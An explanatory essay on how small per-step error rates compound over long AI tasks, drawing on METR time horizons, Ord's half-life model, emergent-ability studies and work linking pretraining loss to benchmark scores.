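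Token-level losses would also help with a question that a reader raised under Lambert's article on Interconnects. If a model gets one step in a hundred wrong, the cause might be random slips, a variety of difficult steps, or one missing ability that it needs repeatedly. If one ability is missing, many related tokens should improve together once a later model acquires it, whereas tokens in a variety of difficult steps should improve at different times. Random slips would appear as tokens that already have a high probability but that the model occasionally fails to choose. Making several attempts at the answer might fix those slips without further pretraining.

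## How small error rates add up over long tasks

Even a very small error rate per step can decide whether a model finishes a long task, because each step is another chance to fail. Lambert's article on Interconnects compares this to chip manufacturing. If a process has 1,000 steps and each works 99.9 per cent of the time, only 36.8 per cent of the output is usable. That share rises to 90 per cent if each step works 99.99 per cent of the time. Lambert applies the same calculation to a 1,000-token answer, and argues that an improvement like the one from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent can make a test that looked impossible look solved.

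### The formula for task length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability p^n. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives

steps at even odds = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

For a small error rate e, ln(p) is very close to −e, so the answer is about 0.69/e. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore makes the longest feasible task about ten times longer.

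| Error rate per step | Success on 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 69 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 36.8% | 693 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 90.5% | 6,931 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 99.0% | 69,314 | 1,005 |

Short tests barely show small differences in per-step accuracy. On a ten-step task, improving that accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent raises the success rate only from 99.0 to 99.9 per cent.

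Most tokens could change without harming the answer, so a token is usually not a step in this sense. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, the choice of token mattered about 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer has about 50 steps, and a model that is 99.9 per cent accurate on each would succeed 95 per cent of the time. Lambert's 1,000 steps correspond to an answer of about 20,000 tokens.

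### What one more nine costs

On a decisive step, only one token is correct, and the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. For small error rates, this loss is almost the same as the error rate, so an accuracy of 99.9 per cent means a loss of 0.001 nats. Over 1,000 such steps, the losses add up to 1 nat, and the chance of getting every step right is e^−1, or 36.8 per cent.

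The scaling law gives a rough estimate of what this improvement would cost. Suppose that errors on decisive steps fall in proportion to the reducible loss, which in the corrected Chinchilla fit is proportional to compute to the power −0.178. Raising accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, a tenfold cut in errors, would then take 10^(1/0.178), or about 400,000, times as much compute. That is roughly the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 repeated three times. At the price worked out earlier, a $67 million training run would become a $27 trillion one.

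This calculation is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that errors on decisive steps follow the average reducible loss. On its assumptions, raising success on the 1,000-step task from 37 to 50 per cent would take about eight times the compute, and reaching 90 per cent would take nearly 40,000 times the compute needed for 50 per cent.

The compounding of errors does not by itself make the poor returns on compute good. A lower error rate allows longer tasks, but if the error rate falls in proportion to reducible loss, task length grows as the same small power of compute, so ten times the compute allows tasks only 1.5 times as long.

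For Lambert's argument to work, either errors on decisive steps must fall faster than the average reducible loss, or longer tasks must be worth far more than their length suggests. A faster fall is possible because gains are uneven across tokens. If decisive errors fell as the cube of the reducible loss, one more nine of reliability would take about 75 times the compute, close to the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Longer reasoning or better checking could also remove errors with little extra compute, but then they, rather than the lower loss, would explain much of the improvement on longer tasks.

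### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how long models can carry out a task correctly when they already know what to do. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so any errors came from carrying out these simple steps.

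The team ran this on seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a correct total fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models kept a correct total for clearly more turns than smaller ones, although most of the models were about equally accurate on a single step.

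Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, whereas the formula assumes that it stays constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with one that contained a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. This drop was almost absent in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But models made more new errors when the record contained more wrong answers, an effect the team calls self-conditioning, and greater size did not reduce it. One plausible reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue patterns in the text, including patterns of mistakes.

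Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were then as accurate after a record full of wrong answers as after a correct one. Their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier totals. Telling models to recheck their work was less successful. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models often failed at the checking, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors when they recalculated.

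In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models all the words at once and searched for the longest list each model could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. The last column applies the compounding formula to their results.

| Model (2025) | Longest list | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
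| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four models would score above 99.8 per cent on a single addition, but GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could. This is good evidence for Lambert's point that small differences in reliability matter over long tasks, but much weaker evidence that lower loss caused those differences. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, failed at four steps, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100. Both were built on the same pretrained base model, so the gain came from post-training and inference compute.

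The paper also argues that task length can grow exponentially even as gains in step accuracy shrink. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing one step, keeping that chance for tasks of two, four, eight and 16 steps requires step accuracies of 71, 84, 92 and 96 per cent. Each gain is smaller than the one before but nearly halves the error rate. If the error rate fell only in proportion to reducible loss, each halving would take about 49 times the compute, so the returns on compute would still be poor.

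Adding up numbers is an artificial task, and doing it well does not guarantee success on real ones. But Sinha and colleagues found that models ranked similarly when they replaced addition with matrix multiplication. They also reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic tests of AI agents and judged that between 20 and 48 per cent resembled self-conditioning, though they concede that whether a step was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

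### METR's time horizons

Real tasks are not divided into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR gives the model many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. In the original data from early 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months.

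Horizons are now far longer. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

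Individual horizon estimates are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks METR had at the time. METR has since added longer ones. Estimates of how long people take to do the tasks are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error the size of the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any one horizon.

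METR's tasks also do not represent all work. A program could score the answers to all of the original tasks. The November update added tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on these. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a week therefore does not mean that a model can replace a person for a week.

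### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), Ord proposed that the compounding formula also explains METR's data, with minutes of human time in place of steps. On this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. If h is its 50 per cent horizon, its success rate on a task of length t is

success = 2^(−t/h)

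The horizon then behaves like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25 per cent chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord attributes this to long tasks consisting of many smaller ones, all of which have to succeed.

Ord judged that this curve fitted roughly as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two, but did not run a formal comparison. The curve predicts that the 80 per cent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. GPT-5, a later model, is further from the prediction, with a ratio of 0.18, based on METR's figures of 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

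The constant-failure-rate model fits people much worse. About half of METR's human testers succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than a fifth succeeded on 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate would mean a success rate of only 0.4 per cent. (Ord's article gives 6.25 per cent, which understates the mismatch.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human curve may combine results from people of different ability.

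### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

success = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The parameter s sets the time scale, and k sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. Newer models had a longer time scale but about the same k.

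*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an alternative explanation that fits the data about as well without assuming that tasks are made of steps. It treats each task as an opponent with a rating, as in chess. In the simplest version, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success.

These curves are similar near the 50 per cent horizon but very different far from it. The table applies each curve to a model with a 40-hour horizon.

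| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 400-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 0.1% |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 6% |
| Odds halve when length doubles | 10 hours | 24 minutes | 9% |

Ord notes that METR's data are not enough to choose between the Weibull curve and METR's own, although their 99 per cent horizons differ by a factor of 20. For work that needs 99 per cent reliability, the same model could be useful for tasks of up to half an hour or only up to two minutes, depending on which curve is right.

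A k below 1 also doesn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but half of tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes. Overall success is 75 per cent at 10 minutes, 47 per cent at 100 and 44 per cent at 200. The combined failure rate falls steeply because only the easier tasks still succeed at long lengths, even though the rate within each task stays the same. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that when k is below 1, no curve of success against task length can rule out a constant or even rising failure rate within each task.

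Zhao also tested whether the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of small calculations, each using the previous result. Every 48-step chain began with the same 24 steps as a shorter chain. In the first experiment, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87 per cent) when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 (72 per cent) when 24 more steps followed. Compounding the error rate from the short chains would give 76 per cent for all 48 steps, which is higher than the model's score on just the first 24 steps of the long chains.

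The drop was larger for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, at 31.5 percentage points on the first 48 steps of a 96-step chain. Longer lists of numbers in the question were the largest single cause for both models. Both models are small and were tested on one kind of puzzle, but the result suggests that multiplying out accuracy measured on short tasks can give wrong estimates for long ones.

METR's data suggest that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute ones, though they would be much more difficult if every minute carried the same risk of failure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, where they re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,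 though both are tenfold increases.

### Slips, hard steps and missing skills

The compounding formula uses only the average error rate, but tasks with the same average can have very different outcomes. The reader who commented on Lambert's article distinguished between errors caused by random slips, by a variety of hard steps and by one missing ability. The table compares these three cases on 100-step tasks, each with an average error rate of 1 per cent per step. It assumes that a test or a proof checker can recognise a correct attempt.

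| Cause of the errors | Success at the first attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every step has a 1% chance of a slip | 37% | 99% |
| One step in 100, scattered at random, is beyond the model | 37% | 37% |
| A tenth of tasks need a missing skill, ten times each | 90% | 90% |

Lambert's factory comparison fits random errors best. Repeated attempts can overcome those fairly easily, but they don't help with a step the model can never do. The commenter thought that a variety of hard steps requires more training at scale, whereas a single missing skill might need only some fine-tuning, another round of scaling, or something that scaling can't provide. The commenter also suggested, without much confidence, that o1's training had added a skill that models of GPT-4's generation lacked.

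Zhao cites a finding from METR's repeated runs that in 83 per cent of cases, all of a model's runs on one task had the same outcome. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 per cent. A model's success therefore depends a good deal on the task, and not only on random slips. We can't tell from these runs whether the failures come from many different hard steps or from a few missing skills.

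Clustered errors also make the estimate of 400,000 times the compute less reliable, because loss is close to the error rate only when errors are rare, and on hard steps they are common. If a model gives the one correct token a probability of 1 per cent, its loss on that step is 4.6 nats. Halving that loss raises the probability only to 10 per cent, so the model still fails nine times in ten. Halving it again raises the probability to 32 per cent, and a third halving raises it to 56 per cent. Loss on a hard step can therefore fall a long way before the model usually succeeds. The compute needed for a longer task then depends on when the model learns the particular skills that task requires, which average loss does not measure.

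A late reduction in loss could therefore be more valuable than the simple calculation implies if it gives the model the last skill it needed for many long tasks. It could also be worth almost nothing if the model still lacks some other skill that each task requires.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The formula treats every error as fatal, but a programmer whose code fails a test can fix it and carry on, and so can a model. If a model repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, its effective error rate is

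e × (1 − r)

Correcting nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many, so it adds a nine of reliability and makes the feasible task ten times as long. Checking takes extra inference compute, but even tripling the compute per answer is a small increase compared with making the training run 400,000 times as large.

A model corrects its errors best when something outside it reveals them. A model that lacks a skill may not detect that it has used the skill wrongly, and rechecking failed in the running-sum experiment because checking is also prone to error. Sinha and colleagues had more success removing old turns from the model's context, which let it sustain longer tasks. They could do this because each new total depends only on the previous one, whereas a long software project may depend on a decision made hours earlier.

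Zhao's experiments also suggest that dividing a task into verified parts helps. When Qwen3-8B received the correct result of step 24 and did steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short chain. But a person or program has to know that the intermediate result is correct.

### Horizons have grown faster than falling loss would predict

METR's time-horizon trend is a rough test of the assumption that errors follow reducible loss. If they do, doubling the horizon takes 49 times the effective compute. Effective compute at the frontier is growing about elevenfold a year, so the horizon would double every 19 or 20 months. METR originally measured a doubling time of seven months, and the latest reported figure is 3.6 months. Even with Epoch AI's much higher guess for software progress, tenfold a year, the predicted doubling time would be about 12 months.

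Errors on these tasks have therefore fallen much faster than the scaling law alone would suggest. This could mean that lower loss helps most on decisive steps, which must be true for Lambert's argument to hold. But OpenAI's figures show that horizons can also grow when loss barely falls. GPT-5's horizon was 27 times as long as GPT-4's, which was about 5 minutes, yet OpenAI's published loss fell only from 0.913 to 0.893 nats. If the floor is 0.5, the middle of the three guesses used earlier, reducible loss fell by 5 per cent. If errors had fallen in proportion, the horizon would have grown by about 5 per cent.

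Some of the horizon's 27-fold increase was in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult, and the change of tokenizer may hide part of the fall in loss. But even counting only growth above 30 minutes, the horizon rose more than fourfold, so post-training, longer reasoning and better tools probably account for most of the increase in that period.

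## Experiments that link loss to test scores

Frontier models differ in much more than their loss, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a lower loss. Researchers instead train many smaller models in the same way, skip post-training, and compare each model's loss with its test scores. Scores usually rise as loss falls, but the shape of the curve depends heavily on the test and on how researchers score it.

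### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper collects dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better. If abilities really appear like this, a small late drop in loss could bring a large gain in capability, and nobody could predict which drop would do so.

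In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring method creates the jump. Of the claimed jumps they examined in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches the reference answer exactly, and the other only if the model gives the right option its highest probability.

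As a made-up example, suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and the loss on those tokens halves with each tenfold increase in compute. The chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss), and the compounding formula gives the chance of getting all ten right.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss per answer token | Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match score |
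|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 10^21 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 10^22 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10^23 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 10^24 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10^25 | 0.025 | 98% | 0.2 | 78% |

Accuracy per token improves steadily from the first row. But on a test of 100 questions, the first model would probably get none right and the second about two, so a researcher with only these two models might well conclude that they lacked the ability.

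Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with GPT-3 models on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump became a steady improvement. It also disappeared when they kept the strict score but set many more problems, because even the smallest models then got some right. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough score.

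Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answers was falling in models whose scores were still near chance. They thought strict marking was at best an incomplete explanation for jumps in scores, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that on multiple-choice tasks, the jumps of Google's LaMDA models also disappeared under a different metric, the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

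Their argument is about whether a gain is predictable, not whether it is valuable. Someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with nine of its ten digits right, so exact match is the right score for them. The choice of score also affects how much later drops in loss add compared with earlier ones. In the example, lowering the loss from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the exact-match score by 9 points, and lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it by 23. Accuracy per token rises by 8 points and then by 9.

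### A threshold at 2.2 nats

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, testing them repeatedly during training. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of the same text. On all 12 tests, models with the same loss had nearly the same score, regardless of their size or the amount of training text. This is good evidence that loss tracks ability better than size does when the text, tokenizer and network design stay the same.

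On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then climbed gradually. These four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese.

The bend remained when Du and colleagues used continuous scores on the two multiple-choice exams. The average probability of the right option stayed at chance until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only to 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. All-or-nothing marking therefore does not fully explain the bend, at least on these tests.

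Experiments with very small models also suggest that some abrupt changes are real:

- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seeds. On an addition task, the results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer.
- *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that models of different sizes mostly acquired one recall ability at the same loss, about 0.065. The smallest acquired it at a loss about 0.02 higher.
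- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training.

The format of the questions may explain part of the bend on MMLU. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, note that small models make measurable progress on multiple-choice tests if researchers compare the probabilities the models assign to the written-out answers. Choosing a letter from a printed list of options is a separate skill that appears only once models reach several billion parameters. A model could therefore get better at identifying correct answers while its score stayed at chance. But this can't explain the bend on the mathematics problems, which have no options. Du and colleagues point out that scores on a reading test with a similar format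 to MMLU improved from the start, and they suspect that the four tests that improved late are harder.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking whether a jump remains when the scoring method, the prompt and the subset of questions are changed, and whether researchers can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

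Du and colleagues' result somewhat supports Pachocki's expectation that new abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code. But they found their threshold of 2.2 by testing models on both sides of it, and that figure applies only to their own text and tokenizer. They also warn that lower losses may not bring any new abilities.

### Averages over many tests

Averaging over many tests smooths out most of the bends. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. The average error on 17 tests followed

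error = a − b × e^(−gL)

where L is the loss and a, b and g are fitted constants. They fitted the curve to small models and used it to predict the error of the largest ones, which took about 20 times as much compute as all the small ones together. For the three collections, the predictions were off by 0.05, 0.14 and 2.9 per cent of the true value. The best of these involved some luck, since leaving a single model out of the fit raised the miss from 0.05 to 10.6 per cent.

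This curve gets steeper as the loss falls, so each drop removes more error than the previous drop of the same size. If g is 1, for example, each drop of 0.1 nats removes about 10 per cent more error than the one before. This directly supports the stronger meaning of "disproportionate", in which later drops add more capability than equal earlier ones.

Each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller drop in loss than the one before, so returns on compute do not necessarily improve. If loss falls as the corrected Chinchilla fit predicts, g would have to be about 16 for the step from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP to remove as much error as the step from 10^25 to 10^26.

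Gadre and colleagues point out that the exact-match formula is a special case of theirs, in which g is the number of tokens that all have to be right. Suppose a task depends on 16 tokens, and the loss on each equals the average reducible loss. The success rate would then rise from 22 to 36 to 51 per cent as compute rose from 10^25 to 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, a nearly equal gain each time. For the step to 10^28 to match the one before it, the task would have to depend on about 24 tokens. Longer answers can therefore make up for the shrinking drops in loss, but only if they get about 1.5 times as long with each tenfold increase in compute, which isn't possible for a short question.

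Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tests because a model with only 154 million parameters could already beat chance on them by ten points, which excludes most abilities that appear late. Predictions were also far less accurate for single tests than for the average. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short description, the predicted error was off by about 80 per cent for two of the three text collections.

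*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 existing models on 12 tests. The models came from many developers and differed in size, tokenizer, design and training text. To make their losses comparable, the paper measured bits per character on recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, with the same context length for every model. Average score and average loss lay close to a straight line, with a correlation of −0.93, and scores typically differed from the line by about 3 points.

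Each equal drop in loss brings the same gain on a straight line, but a larger gain than the last on Gadre and colleagues' curve. Both could describe much the same data, because a gentle curve looks almost straight over a limited range and 3 points of scatter could easily hide the difference. Huang and colleagues tested only well-trained models, and warn that their line may not hold for abilities that have yet to emerge.

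The correlation also depends on the text used to measure loss. Huang and colleagues found that scores on knowledge tests correlated much more weakly with loss on code than with loss on web pages. OpenAI measures its published loss on code, so those figures probably predict programming ability better than general knowledge. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than expected from their loss. They also predicted some of the test material unusually well, which suggested that they had seen it in training, so Huang's team left them out of the mathematics fit.

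### Predicting a single test

An average doesn't tell a developer whether a larger model will pass a particular test. Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy on individual tests in two steps. They first fitted a scaling law of the Chinchilla form to the loss on a test's correct answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. Training the 16 small models they used for this took 1 per cent of the compute used to train the two larger models whose accuracy they wanted to predict.

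They predicted that the larger model, with 13 billion parameters, would score 51.3 on MMLU, and it scored 51.6. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, they predicted 52.7 and it scored 63.8. Across both models, predictions for four of the eight tests were within about 2 points, and predictions for the other four were off by an average of 6.9 points.

An error of 11 points is large compared with the differences such predictions are meant to detect. The two larger models differed by only 1.9 points on ARC-Challenge, although one took more than twice as much compute as the other.

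Part of the difficulty is that accuracy also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. If the probability of the right answer doubles from 10 to 20 per cent, but that of a wrong answer rises from 15 to 30 per cent, the model will still answer incorrectly.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left loss out altogether. The team, at Apple, carried out 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to training compute:

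−ln(accuracy) = A/C^α

In this law, C is compute, A and α are fitted separately for each test, and accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores zero. The law was fitted to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

On five multiple-choice tests, the direct law missed by 2.0 per cent on average, compared with 6.4 and 6.7 per cent for two versions of the two-step method. The paper describes these figures as averages over all benchmarks, but they match the results for only those five tests. Over all 12 tests, the direct law missed by 4.7 per cent. The team blames the two-step method's larger misses on errors in the first step that the second step magnifies. Bhagia and colleagues had found that their two-step method beat a single step on MMLU and HellaSwag, so neither method is clearly better for every test.

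Suppose that, under the direct law, ten times the compute halves the right-hand side of the formula. A score of 10 per cent then rises to 32, 56, 75 and 87 per cent with successive tenfold increases in compute, gains of 22, 25, 19 and 12 points. On any curve of this form, the gain from a given multiple of compute grows until the score reaches about 37 per cent, then shrinks. A developer whose models are still weak at a task can therefore see growing gains in score, even while each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

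Krajewski and colleagues also let models make several attempts at programming problems. Multiplying the number of attempts helped more, as measured by −ln(pass rate), in models with more training compute. Better pretraining therefore seems to make extra inference compute more useful.

### When the training text changes

All these fits assume that the training recipe stays the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of the recipe matter, using over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). For each recipe, they plotted the loss on the correct answers to test questions against the loss on ordinary text. After they subtracted a floor from each loss, the points followed a power law.

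An exponent above 1 in this law would mean that reducible loss falls faster on test answers than on ordinary text, which is close to what Lambert's argument requires. But the curve moved a great deal when the training text changed, and moderately when the tokenizer changed. Replacing a Transformer with Mamba, a very different network design, made little difference, and changing the model size or optimiser settings made almost none.

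Two models with the same loss on ordinary text can therefore score differently on a test because they learned from different text. OpenAI's loss figures are hard to convert into test scores because each change in the company's training text or tokenizer could have shifted the curve that relates loss to scores. No published fit can predict how many points the 0.127-nat fall from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added on any benchmark.

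*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 tests from which Gadre and colleagues had selected 17. Only 18 of the 46, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and then fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply.

They also found that the text used to measure loss can change which models score higher at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, models trained on the RedPajama collection outscored models trained on another collection, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured it on code. Results on the same test can also differ between experiments. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' models but improved smoothly in another group's.

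The figure of 39 per cent probably understates the link between loss and ability in large models. Gadre and colleagues' largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and many of the 46 tests were too hard for most of their models. A narrow range of losses can also hide a trend. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the other group's models but did in Gadre and colleagues', whose losses covered a wider range. Still, the low figure is a good reason to distrust any claim about late drops in loss that relies on one test.

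### Scores, indexes and hours

Whether the gains are disproportionate depends on the unit of capability, even if loss fits test results perfectly. The table shows five invented models whose loss falls by the same amount from each model to the next. Their ability on an index like the ECI also rises in equal steps, but each step multiplies the time horizon by four.

| Loss (nats) | Score on one benchmark | Ability index | Time horizon |
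|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 140 | 15 minutes |
| 0.88 | 27% | 145 | 1 hour |
| 0.86 | 50% | 150 | 4 hours |
| 0.84 | 73% | 155 | 16 hours |
| 0.82 | 88% | 160 | 64 hours |

The gains on the benchmark grow from 15 to 23 points and then shrink back to 15, while those on the index are constant. In hours, the last gain is 64 times the first. The first step removes 17 per cent of the remaining failures and the last removes 56 per cent, so returns measured by failures appear to keep improving even as the gains in score shrink.

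The index and the time horizon are closely related. In METR's fit, a model's ability is the logarithm of its time horizon, so linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the horizon.

The same thing happens with real models. The time horizon METR measures grew by a little over 2 hours from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and by almost 10 hours from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, but the second gain was half as large as the first when measured in doublings (2.4 compared with 4.8).

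Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress on four scales. Progress sped up on three of them: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines usually fitted these scales best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth scale, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

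Epoch AI offers two possible reasons for the exception. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on that setting in reinforcement learning. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three scales that did speed up rely mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. The choice of tasks in an index can therefore matter as much as its units, because an index made mostly of tasks that developers train for will rise faster than one made of other work.

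Capability has no natural unit that would settle which of these scales to use. Stretching or squeezing a scale unevenly keeps the models in the same order, but it can turn shrinking gains into growing ones. Researchers testing whether late drops in loss bring disproportionate gains should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results. It should count something people need, such as the share of a fixed set of software bugs that a model can fix.

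## Models with the same loss and different abilities

OpenAI built GPT-4o and its first full reasoning model, o1, on the same base model, so both have a pretraining loss of 0.904 nats. GPT-4o answers directly, while o1 works through a problem at length before answering. The table lists OpenAI's published losses alongside two capability scores, Epoch AI's public index and Anthropic's internal version of it. The Anthropic scores come from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, as 机器之心 reports them.

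| Model | Loss (nats) | Epoch AI's index | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 125.8 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 128.3 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.3 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137.2 | 137 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.902 | 137.4 | |
| o3 | 0.902 | 146.8 | 149 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 152.0 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | | 176.4 |

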